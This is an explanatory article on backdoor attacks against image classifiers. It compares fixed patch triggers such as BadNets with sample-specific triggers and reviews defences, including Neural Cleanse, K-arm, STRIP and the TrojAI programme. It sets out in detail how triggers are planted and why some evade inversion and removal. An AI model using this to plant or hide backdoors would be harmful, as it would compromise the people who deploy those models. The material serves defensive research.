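# Why sample-specific backdoor triggers resist inversion and removal, compared with fixed patches such as BadNets

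## What a backdoor trigger is, and what it means to invert or remove it

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model and that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when the trigger is present it returns a label the attacker chose, called the target label. For instance, a face recognition system might identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as the head of the company. Research on these attacks took off in 2017, prompted by concern that few organisations build their models from scratch. They download networks that others have trained, pay an outside firm to run the training, or collect training images from the internet, all of which give outsiders some influence over what the model learns. Ordinary testing offers little protection,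 because the tester does not have the trigger and the model behaves normally without it.

The earliest triggers were fixed patterns, with the attacker pasting the same one onto every image. Defenders found ways to reconstruct such a pattern from the model and to make the model stop responding to it. Some attackers then turned to sample-specific triggers, which a rule or a second network computes from each image, and argued that these defeat the defences. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as a trigger and on which defensive task is meant.

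### The BadNets patch

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack that is still the standard example. The attacker stamps a small patch on some of the training images, changes their labels to the target label, and trains on these and the clean images together in the usual way. The patch is the one thing the stamped images have in common, so training can most easily reduce the error on them by making the network predict the target label from the patch, even when the rest of the image points to another label.

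Gu and colleagues first experimented on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. They tested all 90 combinations of a true digit and a different target digit. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than in a network trained without the backdoor, and in some cases slightly lower. At most 0.09% of the images stamped with the trigger did not get the attacker's chosen label. They then trained three networks on US traffic signs, with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. These networks classified between 90% and 94% of stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

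Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign networks that fired only when the trigger was present. A defender who can find such neurons can remove them. The neurons also carried the backdoor over to a new task. A backdoored network whose final layers were retrained to recognise Swedish signs classified 74.9% of clean images correctly, but only 61.6% of images with the trigger.

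One formula covers patches of this kind. In the notation of Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, with t for the pattern, it reads:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the image with the trigger, and t is the pattern, which contains the trigger's colours. The mask m sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel, from 0 (only the original image) to 1 (only the pattern), and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. For the BadNets patch, m is 1 on a few pixels and 0 everywhere else. The attacker uses the same m and t on every image, so a defender who wants to reconstruct the trigger has to find only one mask and one pattern.

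### Triggers that depend on the image

A more general way to write an attack is x′ = G(x), where the trigger function G is any rule or network that turns a clean image x into its triggered version x′. G may add noise, warp the image or shift its colours. The trigger is, loosely, the difference between x′ and x. It is sample-specific if G computes it from the image, so that different images receive different triggers.

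The word "loosely" matters because the patch formula rearranges to x′ − x = m · (t − x), which still contains x. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a pure white patch raises a dark pixel of value 40 by 215 and a light pixel of value 200 by only 55. If the trigger were defined as this difference, even the BadNets patch would vary from image to image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by comparing the patterns that G puts into the images, not the raw changes in pixel values. An attack with a constant pattern is therefore not sample-specific, however the pattern mixes with the picture underneath.

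Some attacks fall between fixed and sample-specific triggers. WaNet, for example, warps each image slightly. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, point out that the attacker generates one warping field and uses it on every image. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, nevertheless lists WaNet among the sample-specific attacks. Both descriptions are defensible, because the warping field is constant but its effect on the pixels depends on the image. Even an attack whose triggers all look different usually relies on a single function G, so a defender who cannot find a common pattern might still hope to find that function, or whatever the triggers have in common inside the network.

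### Visibility is a separate property

It is easy to run "hard to see" together with "different for every image", partly because some well-known attacks are both. The blended attack shows that they come apart. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a whole second picture faintly into each poisoned image:

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · t

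A blended trigger uses the patch formula with the mask set to the same value α across the entire image. The pattern t can be any picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, but it is the same on every triggered image. A small α makes the pattern hard to notice, so the attacker keeps α low in the training data, where somebody might look. The attacker can raise α once the model is in use, because a stronger blend succeeds more often. Against a face recognition model, 115 poisoned images among roughly 600,000 were enough for a success rate above 80%.

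Sample-specific triggers can also be clearly visible, as in Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, which draws a different pattern for each image. Wu and colleagues classify four of the attacks as follows.

| | Same trigger on every image | Trigger computed from each image |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | BadNets | Input-aware attack (Nguyen and Tran) |
| Invisible | Blended attack (Chen and colleagues) | Hidden-message attack (Li and colleagues) |

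BadNets and the hidden-message attack differ in both of the properties in this table. If a defence works against BadNets but fails against the hidden-message attack, we cannot tell from that result alone which property caused the failure. The attacks also differ in trigger size, which the table omits. The BadNets patch covers a few pixels, whereas both invisible attacks alter the whole image, and a defence that searches for a small trigger may miss them for that reason alone.

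### What the attacker controls

In the weaker threat model, the attacker can only add poisoned images to the training data. Li and colleagues assume this attacker neither knows nor changes anything else about the training. Chen and colleagues assume even less access, as their attacker has not seen the rest of the training set either. Changing the labels can expose the attack because, as Guo and colleagues note, anyone who inspects the data can easily spot a mislabeled image.

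In the stronger threat model, the attacker runs the training. Gu and colleagues imagine a customer who specifies a network's architecture, sends it to a contractor and gets back trained weights. The customer accepts them if the network's accuracy on a private set of test images is high enough. The contractor may alter the data, the settings of the learning algorithm or the weights. BadNets hardly needs this freedom, and Wu and colleagues classify it as data poisoning. The input-aware attack requires control of training because Nguyen and Tran train the trigger generator jointly with the classifier and add terms to the training objective that keep the triggers distinct. Li and colleagues argue that needing control of the training objective makes the attack much less of a threat in practice.

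The defender's options also depend on whether the attacker controlled training. If the attacker only poisoned the data, an honest trainer can search the training set and remove suspicious images. A customer who receives a finished model has only the model and perhaps a few clean images. So a BadNets model and an input-aware model differ both in the trigger and in how much the attacker could shape the network around it.

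### Measuring attacks and defences

Three numbers describe most attacks: the poisoning rate, the benign accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a classifier distinguishes ten kinds of object, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the test set has 1,000 images of each kind. If the attacker puts the trigger on 5,000 of the training images, the poisoning rate is 10%. If the trained model labels 9,400 of the clean test images correctly, its benign accuracy is 94%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 9,000 test images outside the target class. If the model gives 8,910 of them the target label, the ASR is 99%. The tester leaves out images of the target class because correct answers on them would count as successful attacks.

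A good defence lowers the ASR and leaves benign accuracy roughly where it was. If a defence cuts the ASR to 3% and benign accuracy to 92%, neither figure measures how many of the other 97% of triggered images the model classifies correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images to which the model gives their true label. If robust accuracy were 85% in this example, the remaining 12% of triggered images would receive a label that is neither the attacker's nor the right one.

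They also combine the changes in ASR and benign accuracy into a single score, the defence effectiveness rate. They subtract the fall in benign accuracy from the fall in ASR, add one and divide by two, counting any rise as a fall of zero. The defence above scores (0.96 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.97, while a defence that changes nothing still scores 0.5. When Wu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images, most defences scored well against BadNets. Most scored poorly against the blended attack on all four datasets, although its trigger is also fixed.

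### Four defensive tasks

Defending against a backdoor can mean at least four different tasks, and a method may succeed at one and fail at the others.

Detection means determining only whether a given model contains a backdoor, which need not involve knowing what the trigger looks like. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes one approach that trains a second classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The drawback is that the defender must first train thousands of example models.

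In trigger inversion, a defender tries to reconstruct a working trigger from the model and some clean images. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign clean images to a given label, and repeats the search for every label. The reconstructed trigger need not match the attacker's pixel for pixel, but it must activate the backdoor on images not used in the search. If inversion succeeds, the defender also learns the target label and can use the reconstructed trigger to try to repair the model.

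Removal changes the model so that the trigger no longer works. Guo and colleagues require removal to be "harmless", meaning that the attack success rate (ASR) should drop close to zero while accuracy on clean images stays about the same. A defender who has inverted the trigger can add the reconstruction to correctly labeled images and train the model to ignore it. Other methods don't need inversion. The defender can continue training the model on clean images or, as in Fine-Pruning, remove neurons that stay inactive on those images. Nguyen and Tran observe that Fine-Pruning cannot establish whether a model had a backdoor. A defender can therefore remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing its trigger, so evidence that a trigger resists inversion does not show that it resists removal.

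The last task is to handle a single input without changing the model. The defender either rejects a suspicious image or tries to recover its correct label despite the trigger. STRIP, for example, overlays other pictures on the incoming image and checks how much the predictions vary. They should vary widely for a clean image, so if the label hardly changes, a trigger is probably causing it.

NIST expects triggers that change with the input to make trigger reconstruction and model inspection harder, because both generally assume a fixed pattern. This is a judgement about how the methods work, and it concerns finding the backdoor more than removing it.

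The person who inverts or removes a trigger is usually a defender, such as a company that has bought a model or a trainer who distrusts part of the data. But a model's owner may also plant a backdoor as a hidden mark that proves where the model came from if somebody copies it. In that case, the thief wants to find and remove the trigger, which the owner hopes will last.

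## How a fixed patch is recovered and removed

A BadNets patch sends almost any image to the target label. A defender can look for this effect, because a clean network rarely responds so strongly to one small change across all images. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, bases its trigger inversion method on this observation. It assumes the defender is a customer who has the finished model, a set of correctly labelled clean images, and enough computing power to retrain the model.

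### One mask and one pattern for each class

To make a clean traffic-sign network label every sign as a speed limit, a defender would normally have to alter a large part of each picture, because the change must outweigh everything that marks the sign as something else. If the network has a backdoor leading to that label, adding the attacker's patch is enough. The smallest change that sends all images to the target label therefore cannot be larger than the patch, and it should be much smaller than the smallest change for any other label.

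Neural Cleanse estimates this smallest change for each class in turn. It uses the patch formula x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t, but now the mask m and the pattern t are unknowns. For a class y, the defender looks for the single m and t that minimise the following loss over all the clean images x:

ℓ(y, f((1 − m) · x + m · t)) + λ · |m|

Here f is the model's prediction, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error that is small when the model gives class y a high probability. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values over all pixels, so a fully opaque 4 × 4 patch has size 16. The weight λ sets how much the mask's size counts relative to the error.

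The loss needs both terms. With only the error term, the defender could set the mask to 1 everywhere and make t an ordinary picture of class y, which the model would label correctly even without a backdoor. With only the size term, the mask would shrink to nothing. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class y, which gives roughly the smallest mask that does this.

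The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a slight change in each value of m and t would alter the loss, then moves them all a little in the direction that lowers it. This requires values that can change gradually, so the search allows intermediate mask values that a BadNets patch never uses. Because the same m and t have to work on every image, changes that help with all of them, as part of the attacker's patch would, tend to stay, while changes that help with one image but hurt with the rest tend to disappear.

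### Picking out the abnormal class

The search returns a mask for every class, whether or not the model has a backdoor. What gives a backdoor away is that one mask is much smaller than the others. Wang and colleagues measure this with an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median of how far each mask's size is from the median size. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, a class with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier. The defender flags only unusually small outliers, because an unusually large mask just means the class is hard to reach.

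In an invented example, a model with ten classes yields masks of size 9, 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110. The median is 99. The distances from it are 90, 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 11, and their median is 4. The class with the mask of size 9 therefore scores 90 / (1.4826 × 4), or about 15, and the defender concludes that it is the target label. If the defender had used the mean and standard deviation, the same class would have scored only about 3, because the tiny mask lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

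Wang and colleagues tested the method on four BadNets models, which recognised handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces from two collections (YouTube Face and PubFig). The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image, and the attack success rate (ASR) was above 97% in all four models. They also tested two face recognition models backdoored with the Trojan attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean versions were below 2.

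Identifying the target label was slightly less reliable. In the YouTube Face model, which distinguishes 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse flagged the target label along with 23 uninfected ones. Searching every class of that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping each search early, then finishing it only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others.

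### Why an approximate reconstruction is often enough

The recovered patches were in the same corner as the originals but did not match them exactly. The attacker's mask had size 16 in the digit model and 576 in the PubFig model, while the recovered masks had sizes 12 and 171. In the colour models, many of the recovered pixels were not white. Wang and colleagues explain that the network may never have learned the exact shape and colour of the patch, and that the size penalty removes pixels not needed to trigger the backdoor.

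Even so, every recovered trigger had an ASR above 97.5%. A repair depends on whether the recovered trigger works through the same part of the network as the original, so Wang and colleagues examined the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the trigger. In the traffic-sign model, these neurons had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 270 on images with the recovered trigger and 304 on images with the original. The two triggers' activations were similar enough to build a filter that rejects any input that activates these neurons too strongly. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of the images carrying the attacker's patch in each of the BadNets models.

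In the Trojan models, the recovered pattern appeared in a different part of the image and was far smaller than the original trigger. In one case its mask size was 311, compared with 3,481 for the original. It activated the backdoor, but excited the relevant neurons about half as strongly as the original. The filter then missed 4.3% of triggered images in one Trojan model and 28.5% in the other. A recovered pattern can therefore work as a trigger but still be a poor approximation of the one the attacker will use.

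### Pruning and retraining

Once the defender has recovered the trigger, Wang and colleagues offer two ways to repair the model. One is to prune the neurons that the trigger activates, which means setting their output to zero. The defender ranks the neurons by how much more active they are on images with the recovered trigger than on clean images, then prunes them, starting with the largest difference, until the recovered trigger stops working.

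Although 1% of the neurons were enough to activate the backdoor, the defender had to prune about 30% of them in the traffic-sign model to bring the ASR close to zero, which lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can still activate the backdoor after the top ones are pruned. The choice of layer also mattered. The second-to-last layer of the YouTube Face model has only 160 neurons, and pruning there cut accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead brought the ASR below 1% in all four BadNets models, while removing at most 8% of the neurons and lowering accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

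The alternative, which Wang and colleagues call unlearning, is to retrain the model on correctly labelled images that carry the recovered trigger. They took a sample of clean images equal to 10% of the training set (or the whole set for PubFig, which is small), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of the sample, and trained for a single pass. They measured the attack success rate afterwards with the attacker's original patch.

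| BadNets model | ASR before | ASR after retraining with the recovered trigger | ASR after retraining with the original trigger | ASR after retraining on clean images only | Accuracy before and after retraining with the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% | 98.5% → 97.7% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% | 96.5% → 92.9% |
| YouTube Face | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 97.5% → 97.9% |
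| PubFig faces | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% | 95.7% → 97.4% |

Retraining with the recovered trigger worked nearly as well as retraining with the real one. One pass over clean images alone barely affected the backdoor, so the reconstruction, rough as it was, accounts for almost all of the improvement. (Longer or more elaborate retraining without a trigger can do better.)

Pruning can fail when the recovered trigger is a poor match for the original, as in the Trojan models. After Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in one of these models, the recovered trigger succeeded only 10.1% of the time, but the original still succeeded 87.3% of the time. A real defender would have seen only the lower number. Retraining with the recovered trigger worked better, reducing the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%. However, retraining on clean images also worked well for these two models, so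 less of the improvement can be attributed to the recovered trigger.

### Larger patches and several patches at once

Wang and colleagues also varied the patch's colour and size. A square of randomly coloured pixels was no harder to detect than a white one. Larger patches were harder to detect because they lead to larger recovered masks, which stand out less from the masks of clean classes. On the 32-pixel-wide traffic sign images, the method stopped detecting the backdoor once the square was larger than 14 × 14. The limit depends on how much change the clean classes require, and was 18% of the image for the digits and 39% for YouTube Face.

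Detection also failed when the attacker planted separate backdoors for many labels, because small masks were then no longer unusual. The anomaly index was of little use once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels were infected. The search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label, and retraining against the recovered triggers for all 43 labels cut the average ASR to 2.83%, even when every label had a backdoor.

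An attacker can also use several triggers for one target label. Wang and colleagues activated the same backdoor with nine white squares, each in a different position. A single round of inversion and retraining found and repaired only one, but three rounds cut the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%. The squares had the same shape and colour, so retraining against one presumably weakened some of the others. Sample-specific triggers vary far more, with a different pattern for every image.

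### Later searches for a pattern

Several later methods also reconstruct a single pattern but search for it differently. ABS first stimulates individual neurons to find any that push many different images towards one label, then searches for an input pattern that activates them. TABOR adds further penalties to the loss, for example against patterns scattered across the image, because an attacker's patch is usually compact.

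K-arm reduces scanning time by not searching every class to the end. It repeatedly chooses one class to work on, favouring those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so a class that starts badly can still get another turn. A team at Purdue University developed K-arm during TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), says K-arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse, with slightly better accuracy. It also describes a model in which the target label's mask was still larger than many others after several rounds of optimisation. A defender who stopped early and kept only the smallest masks could have missed the target label, whereas K-arm also took into account how fast its mask was shrinking.

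In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues changed the optimisation itself. In Neural Cleanse the mask multiplies the pattern, so the best value of each depends on the other. This creates many local minima, where no small adjustment improves the solution although a better one exists elsewhere. The search also tends to leave faint changes on hundreds of pixels, which together contribute too much to the result for the defender to delete them.

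Tao and colleagues removed the mask and gave each pixel two variables, one for brightening and one for darkening. Both pass through a curve that is flat at each end, so a pixel can settle at no change or at a large change, and the penalty favours no change unless the trigger depends on that pixel. In a clean network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they searched for a pattern that would make the network classify planes as dogs. Neural Cleanse altered 725 pixels and succeeded on 66% of the images, while the new method altered 39 pixels and succeeded on 83%. When they put their optimiser into K-arm and ran it on 300 TrojAI models, detection accuracy rose by 2%, from close to 90%.

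Tao and colleagues also tested their new optimiser on WaNet, an image-warping attack. Neural Cleanse missed the WaNet models on all four datasets, with anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74. The new optimiser detected them all, with indices between 2.25 and 3.15. Tao and colleagues found that the models had learned simple features, such as curly lines, which a fixed pattern can imitate. A search for one pattern can therefore sometimes detect a backdoor even when the trigger changes each image's pixels differently. However, WaNet uses the same warping field for every image, and detecting the backdoor does not show that the curly lines would be good enough to repair the model.

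### Patterns that no attacker planted

Clean networks also contain shortcuts, such as the plane-to-dog pattern, so a defender who finds a small pattern that works on many images has to decide whether anybody put it there. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, show how such shortcuts can defeat Neural Cleanse even on an ordinary BadNets patch. In one CIFAR-10 model, the search settled on a pattern that looked like an airplane, and the network classified the stamped images as airplanes. When the search stops at a pattern like this instead of the real trigger, the target label's mask no longer stands out, because classes without a backdoor have such patterns too.

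One remedy is to calibrate the search against a repaired copy of the model. The defender makes this copy by retraining the model on a small set of trusted images, without knowing the trigger. The search then looks for a pattern that makes the suspect model predict class y while the repaired copy still predicts the correct label. A pattern that resembles class y, such as an airplane-like pattern when y is "airplane", would change both models' predictions and so fail this test, but the attacker's patch should change only the suspect model's. The anomaly score compares the pattern's effect on the two models, so it does not depend on mask size.

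Lukas and Kerschbaum report detection as an AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On CIFAR-10, the calibrated search had an AUC of only 0.56 when the attacker had poisoned 5 of the 50,000 training images, although the trigger worked 69% of the time. With 20 poisoned images, the trigger worked 99% of the time and the AUC was 0.80. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, the AUC was about 0.96 with 4,000 poisoned images. Plain Neural Cleanse did worse in every comparison. Wang and colleagues, who poisoned 10–20% of the training data, reported far better detection. Their higher poisoning rate probably explains some of the difference, because poisoning more images made the attack both more effective and easier to detect in Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests.

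Repair with the recovered trigger also went less well. Lukas and Kerschbaum count a model as repaired if the ASR falls to 5% or less, and they stop the repair if accuracy drops by more than 2 percentage points. (The traffic-sign model of Wang and colleagues lost 3.6 points.) With clean images equal to 5% of the training set, Neural Cleanse left BadNets with an ASR of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 62% on ImageNet. With 1%, the ASRs were 13% and 83%. The explanation is that the recovered pattern was often too unlike the real patch, even when its mask was small. Each figure comes from a single run, but this explanation fits what happened when Wang and colleagues pruned the Trojan models. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that in larger models, Neural Cleanse tended to detect the backdoor without reconstructing the trigger well. In smaller models, it often missed the backdoor but reconstructed the trigger well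 when it did detect the backdoor.

Another way to sort planted triggers from natural ones is to check whether the pattern just adds the features that normally separate two classes. Ex-Ray, also from the Purdue team, finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of the two classes, also swap the model's predictions. It then does the same for images with and without the recovered trigger. If the two sets of neurons overlap heavily, the trigger is probably natural. Reese and colleagues report that this check raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17–41%, which suggests that many of the original alarms were false.

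### Results from the TrojAI programme

TrojAI provides the broadest test of inversion so far. The US intelligence research agency IARPA started the programme in 2020, and research teams submitted detectors for testing on models the organisers had withheld. Inversion gave acceptable results in more than half the test rounds, and Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, particularly as the models grew larger. Their AUC figures for the image classification rounds are as follows.

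| Round | Purdue | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

Purdue also scored 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds on object detection, where a model locates objects as well as naming them. Scores ranged from 0.61 to 1.00 across the 17 rounds that the final report lists under inversion, which include text, games and malware. Some of the perfect scores are weak evidence that triggers can be recovered, because SRI's method for game-playing agents does not reconstruct a trigger and Purdue's method for language models reconstructs the attacker's intended output instead.

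Even the image scores measure only detection. One of SRI's methods, TopoTrigger, favours compact patterns, generates several candidates, and passes their shape and colour to a second network trained on many example models to recognise which candidates indicate a backdoor. Such a detector can succeed with a reconstruction that would be useless for repairing the model. The programme's triggers also ranged from coloured polygons to Instagram-style filters, and the overall scores do not show results for each type separately.

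Reese and colleagues report that inversion takes a lot of computation and careful tuning. In one object-detection round, the time limit was 10 minutes per model, but existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average. Purdue's specialised method reduced this to a few hundred seconds. They also note that inversion can be difficult when several triggers lead to the same label or when a trigger resembles ordinary image content. They consider removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be sure that nothing remains.

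According to Reese and colleagues, inversion assumes that the trigger is consistent and small in feature space (the activations of the network's inner layers), and this may not hold for complex or adaptive triggers. Of inversion's limits, this one is the most relevant to sample-specific triggers.

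## The argument that a trigger tied to each image cannot be recovered

Pattern inversion works on BadNets because the same small patch sends almost any image to the target label. Nguyen and Tran call this reliance on one trigger "an Achilles heel" and propose giving each image a trigger that fails on every other image. Li and colleagues make a similar diagnosis. Stated as strongly as possible, the argument is:

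1. Pattern inversion looks for one small pattern that sends many clean images to the same label. The target label gives itself away because its pattern is unusually small.
2. A non-reusable trigger activates the backdoor only on the image for which the attacker made it.
3. Therefore no small pattern activates the backdoor on many images at once.
4. The search for the target label then has to fall back on the kind of large pattern that works for any label. The target label looks like the rest, and the defender recovers nothing of the trigger.

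Besides giving each image a different trigger, the attacker has to train the model to ignore a trigger on any image other than the one it was made for. If each trigger also worked on other images, many patterns would expose the backdoor instead of one, and the defender would need to find only one of them.

### An example with nine-pixel triggers

Suppose a defender has 100 clean images of 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels each. In a model without a backdoor, suppose a pattern has to cover about 100 pixels to send all these images to any one label. If the attacker used a fixed 9-pixel patch that sends all 100 images to the target label, the defender's search for that label can find a pattern of about 9 pixels, which makes the label stand out clearly.

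Now suppose that each image needs its own 9 pixels. A single pattern containing all 100 triggers could need up to 900 pixels, or 88% of the image. It would need fewer if some triggers used the same colours at the same pixels. But if two triggers require different colours at the same pixel, no single pattern can contain both. The search doesn't need such a pattern anyway, because it can reach the target label with about 100 pixels, just as it can for any other label.

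Partial matches also do little to guide the search, because a pixel that matches one image's trigger enlarges the mask without helping on the other 99 images.

Even the 900-pixel pattern might fail. It would put one matching trigger and 99 mismatched ones on every image, and a model trained to ignore mismatched triggers may ignore the combination too. The pattern would also cover most of the image that the trigger has to match.

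However, 900 is the worst case for the defender. One generator makes all the triggers, and it may use certain colours or positions more often than others. A much smaller pattern built from these common features might then work on many of the images.

### Why a trigger found on one image proves nothing

A defender could instead search one image at a time. In the example, the search on a single image might well find its 9 pixels. But similar small changes, known as adversarial perturbations, can also make a clean network assign almost any label to almost any image, so finding one does not show that the network has a backdoor.

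Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured how few pixels an attacker has to change to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Over 1,000 test images, the average was 5.9 pixels for the easiest wrong label, 13 for a typical one and 24 for the hardest, and the attack always succeeded. On ImageNet, they could reach any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel's value, a change nobody could see. So if a defender finds 9 pixels that send one image to "airplane", those pixels could be the attacker's trigger or an ordinary weakness of the network.

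With a fixed trigger, the defender can tell whether a change is the trigger by trying it on other images. Huster and Ekwedike (2021) based a detection method on this in *TOP*. For each image in a set, they computed a change to a few pixels that strongly disturbed the network's prediction, then added that change to every image in the set. The fool rate is the share of all these combinations of image and change in which the predicted class changed. They tested two kinds of network on Fashion MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

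| Trigger in the training data | Fool rate, convolutional network | Fool rate, fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Checkerboard patch | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Watermark | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Three inverted pixels | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| One inverted pixel | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The inverted-pixel triggers are the most relevant here because they depend on the image. The three-pixel version reflects each pixel around its average value, so dark pixels become bright and bright ones become dark. Although the attacker never inserts a constant pattern, the defender's changes carried over from image to image at least as readily as with the checkerboard. The argument needs triggers that cannot be reused, and variation alone does not guarantee this, because a trigger can vary with the image and still leave the model open to a fixed pattern.

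Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, give the reuse test a precise threshold. They take two random images from the same class and find a change for each that is close to the smallest one that alters its label. They then try each change on the other image. The expected transferability, ET, is the probability that such a change works on the other image:

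ET = ½ + ½ · (P(both work) − P(neither works))

The formula follows from counting. Each pair of images gives two attempts at reuse, with two successes if both changes work, one if only one works, and none if neither does. If both changes work as often as neither does, exactly half of all attempts succeed.

In a clean network, "neither" should be more common, because a change that makes the network misclassify many images usually has to be much larger than one that works on a single image. ET should then be at most ½. With a fixed trigger, the smallest change for either image is likely to resemble the trigger and therefore work on both, which pushes ET above ½. The test examines each class separately, so it can handle a model with only two classes, where Neural Cleanse has too few masks to identify an outlier. Perfectly non-reusable triggers would still defeat the test, because neither image's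 change would work on the other and ET would be close to 0, as it can be in a clean network.

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) describes a detector with the same dependence. It compares the change computed for one image with a change computed for many images together. If the model has a fixed trigger, the two changes should be similar for the target label because both use the same shortcut. If each trigger works only on its own image, the change computed for many images has no such shortcut to use.

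A backdoor with non-reusable triggers cannot be verified by reusing a trigger on other images. Nguyen and Tran conclude that it cannot be verified at all, which is too strong. Their argument leaves open whether a planted trigger differs from adversarial noise in some other way, such as in the activations it produces.

Because these triggers resemble adversarial noise, it is unclear why an attacker would want the backdoor. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, suggest that an attacker who wants to target particular inputs might prefer adversarial examples, which do not require tampering with the model or its training data. The backdoor's main advantage is probably that its triggers are quick to generate. Nguyen and Tran's generator produces one for a new image in under 3 milliseconds, whereas an adversarial example usually requires a new search for each image.

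### Whether other defences share the assumption

Li and colleagues argue that STRIP, SentiNet and the pruning of inactive neurons, as well as inversion, rely on every image having the same trigger. This is roughly true of STRIP and SentiNet but doubtful for pruning.

STRIP blends an incoming image with, say, 100 clean pictures. For each blend, it calculates the entropy of the prediction, −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, where yᵢ is the probability the network gives class i. The entropy is 0 if one label gets all the probability and about 3.3 if ten labels share it equally. STRIP averages the entropies and rejects the image if the average is unusually low. Blending a clean handwritten 8 with other digits normally produces high-entropy predictions. If the 8 carries a fixed trigger for the label 7, the network gives 7 a high probability whichever picture the 8 is blended with, so the entropy stays low.

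Gao and colleagues set STRIP's threshold to reject 1% of clean images. At that threshold, it missed none of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 1.85% of the MNIST images with a small square as the trigger. STRIP also perfectly separated clean images from images entirely overlaid with a faint Hello Kitty picture, so it does not depend on the trigger being small.

STRIP depends on the trigger still working when the image underneath changes. If the trigger has to match its image, blending in another picture breaks the match and switches the backdoor off, so the entropy of the model's predictions looks normal. Li and colleagues describe this assumption too narrowly, because STRIP could still detect triggers that differed for every image, provided each one worked on any image and survived the blending.

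Conversely, a fixed patch can make STRIP less effective if the patch works only on some images. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to classify seven kinds of object as "horse" when the patch was present. The patch succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP appears ineffective here unless the defender already has some triggered images to learn from.

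*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) also examines one incoming image at a time. It uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the areas that most influenced a prediction. The hottest area may include ordinary content as well as the trigger, such as a face next to a patch. SentiNet therefore makes heatmaps for other plausible labels too and subtracts the areas they share with the first. It pastes what remains onto a set of clean images and counts how many switch to the incoming image's predicted label.

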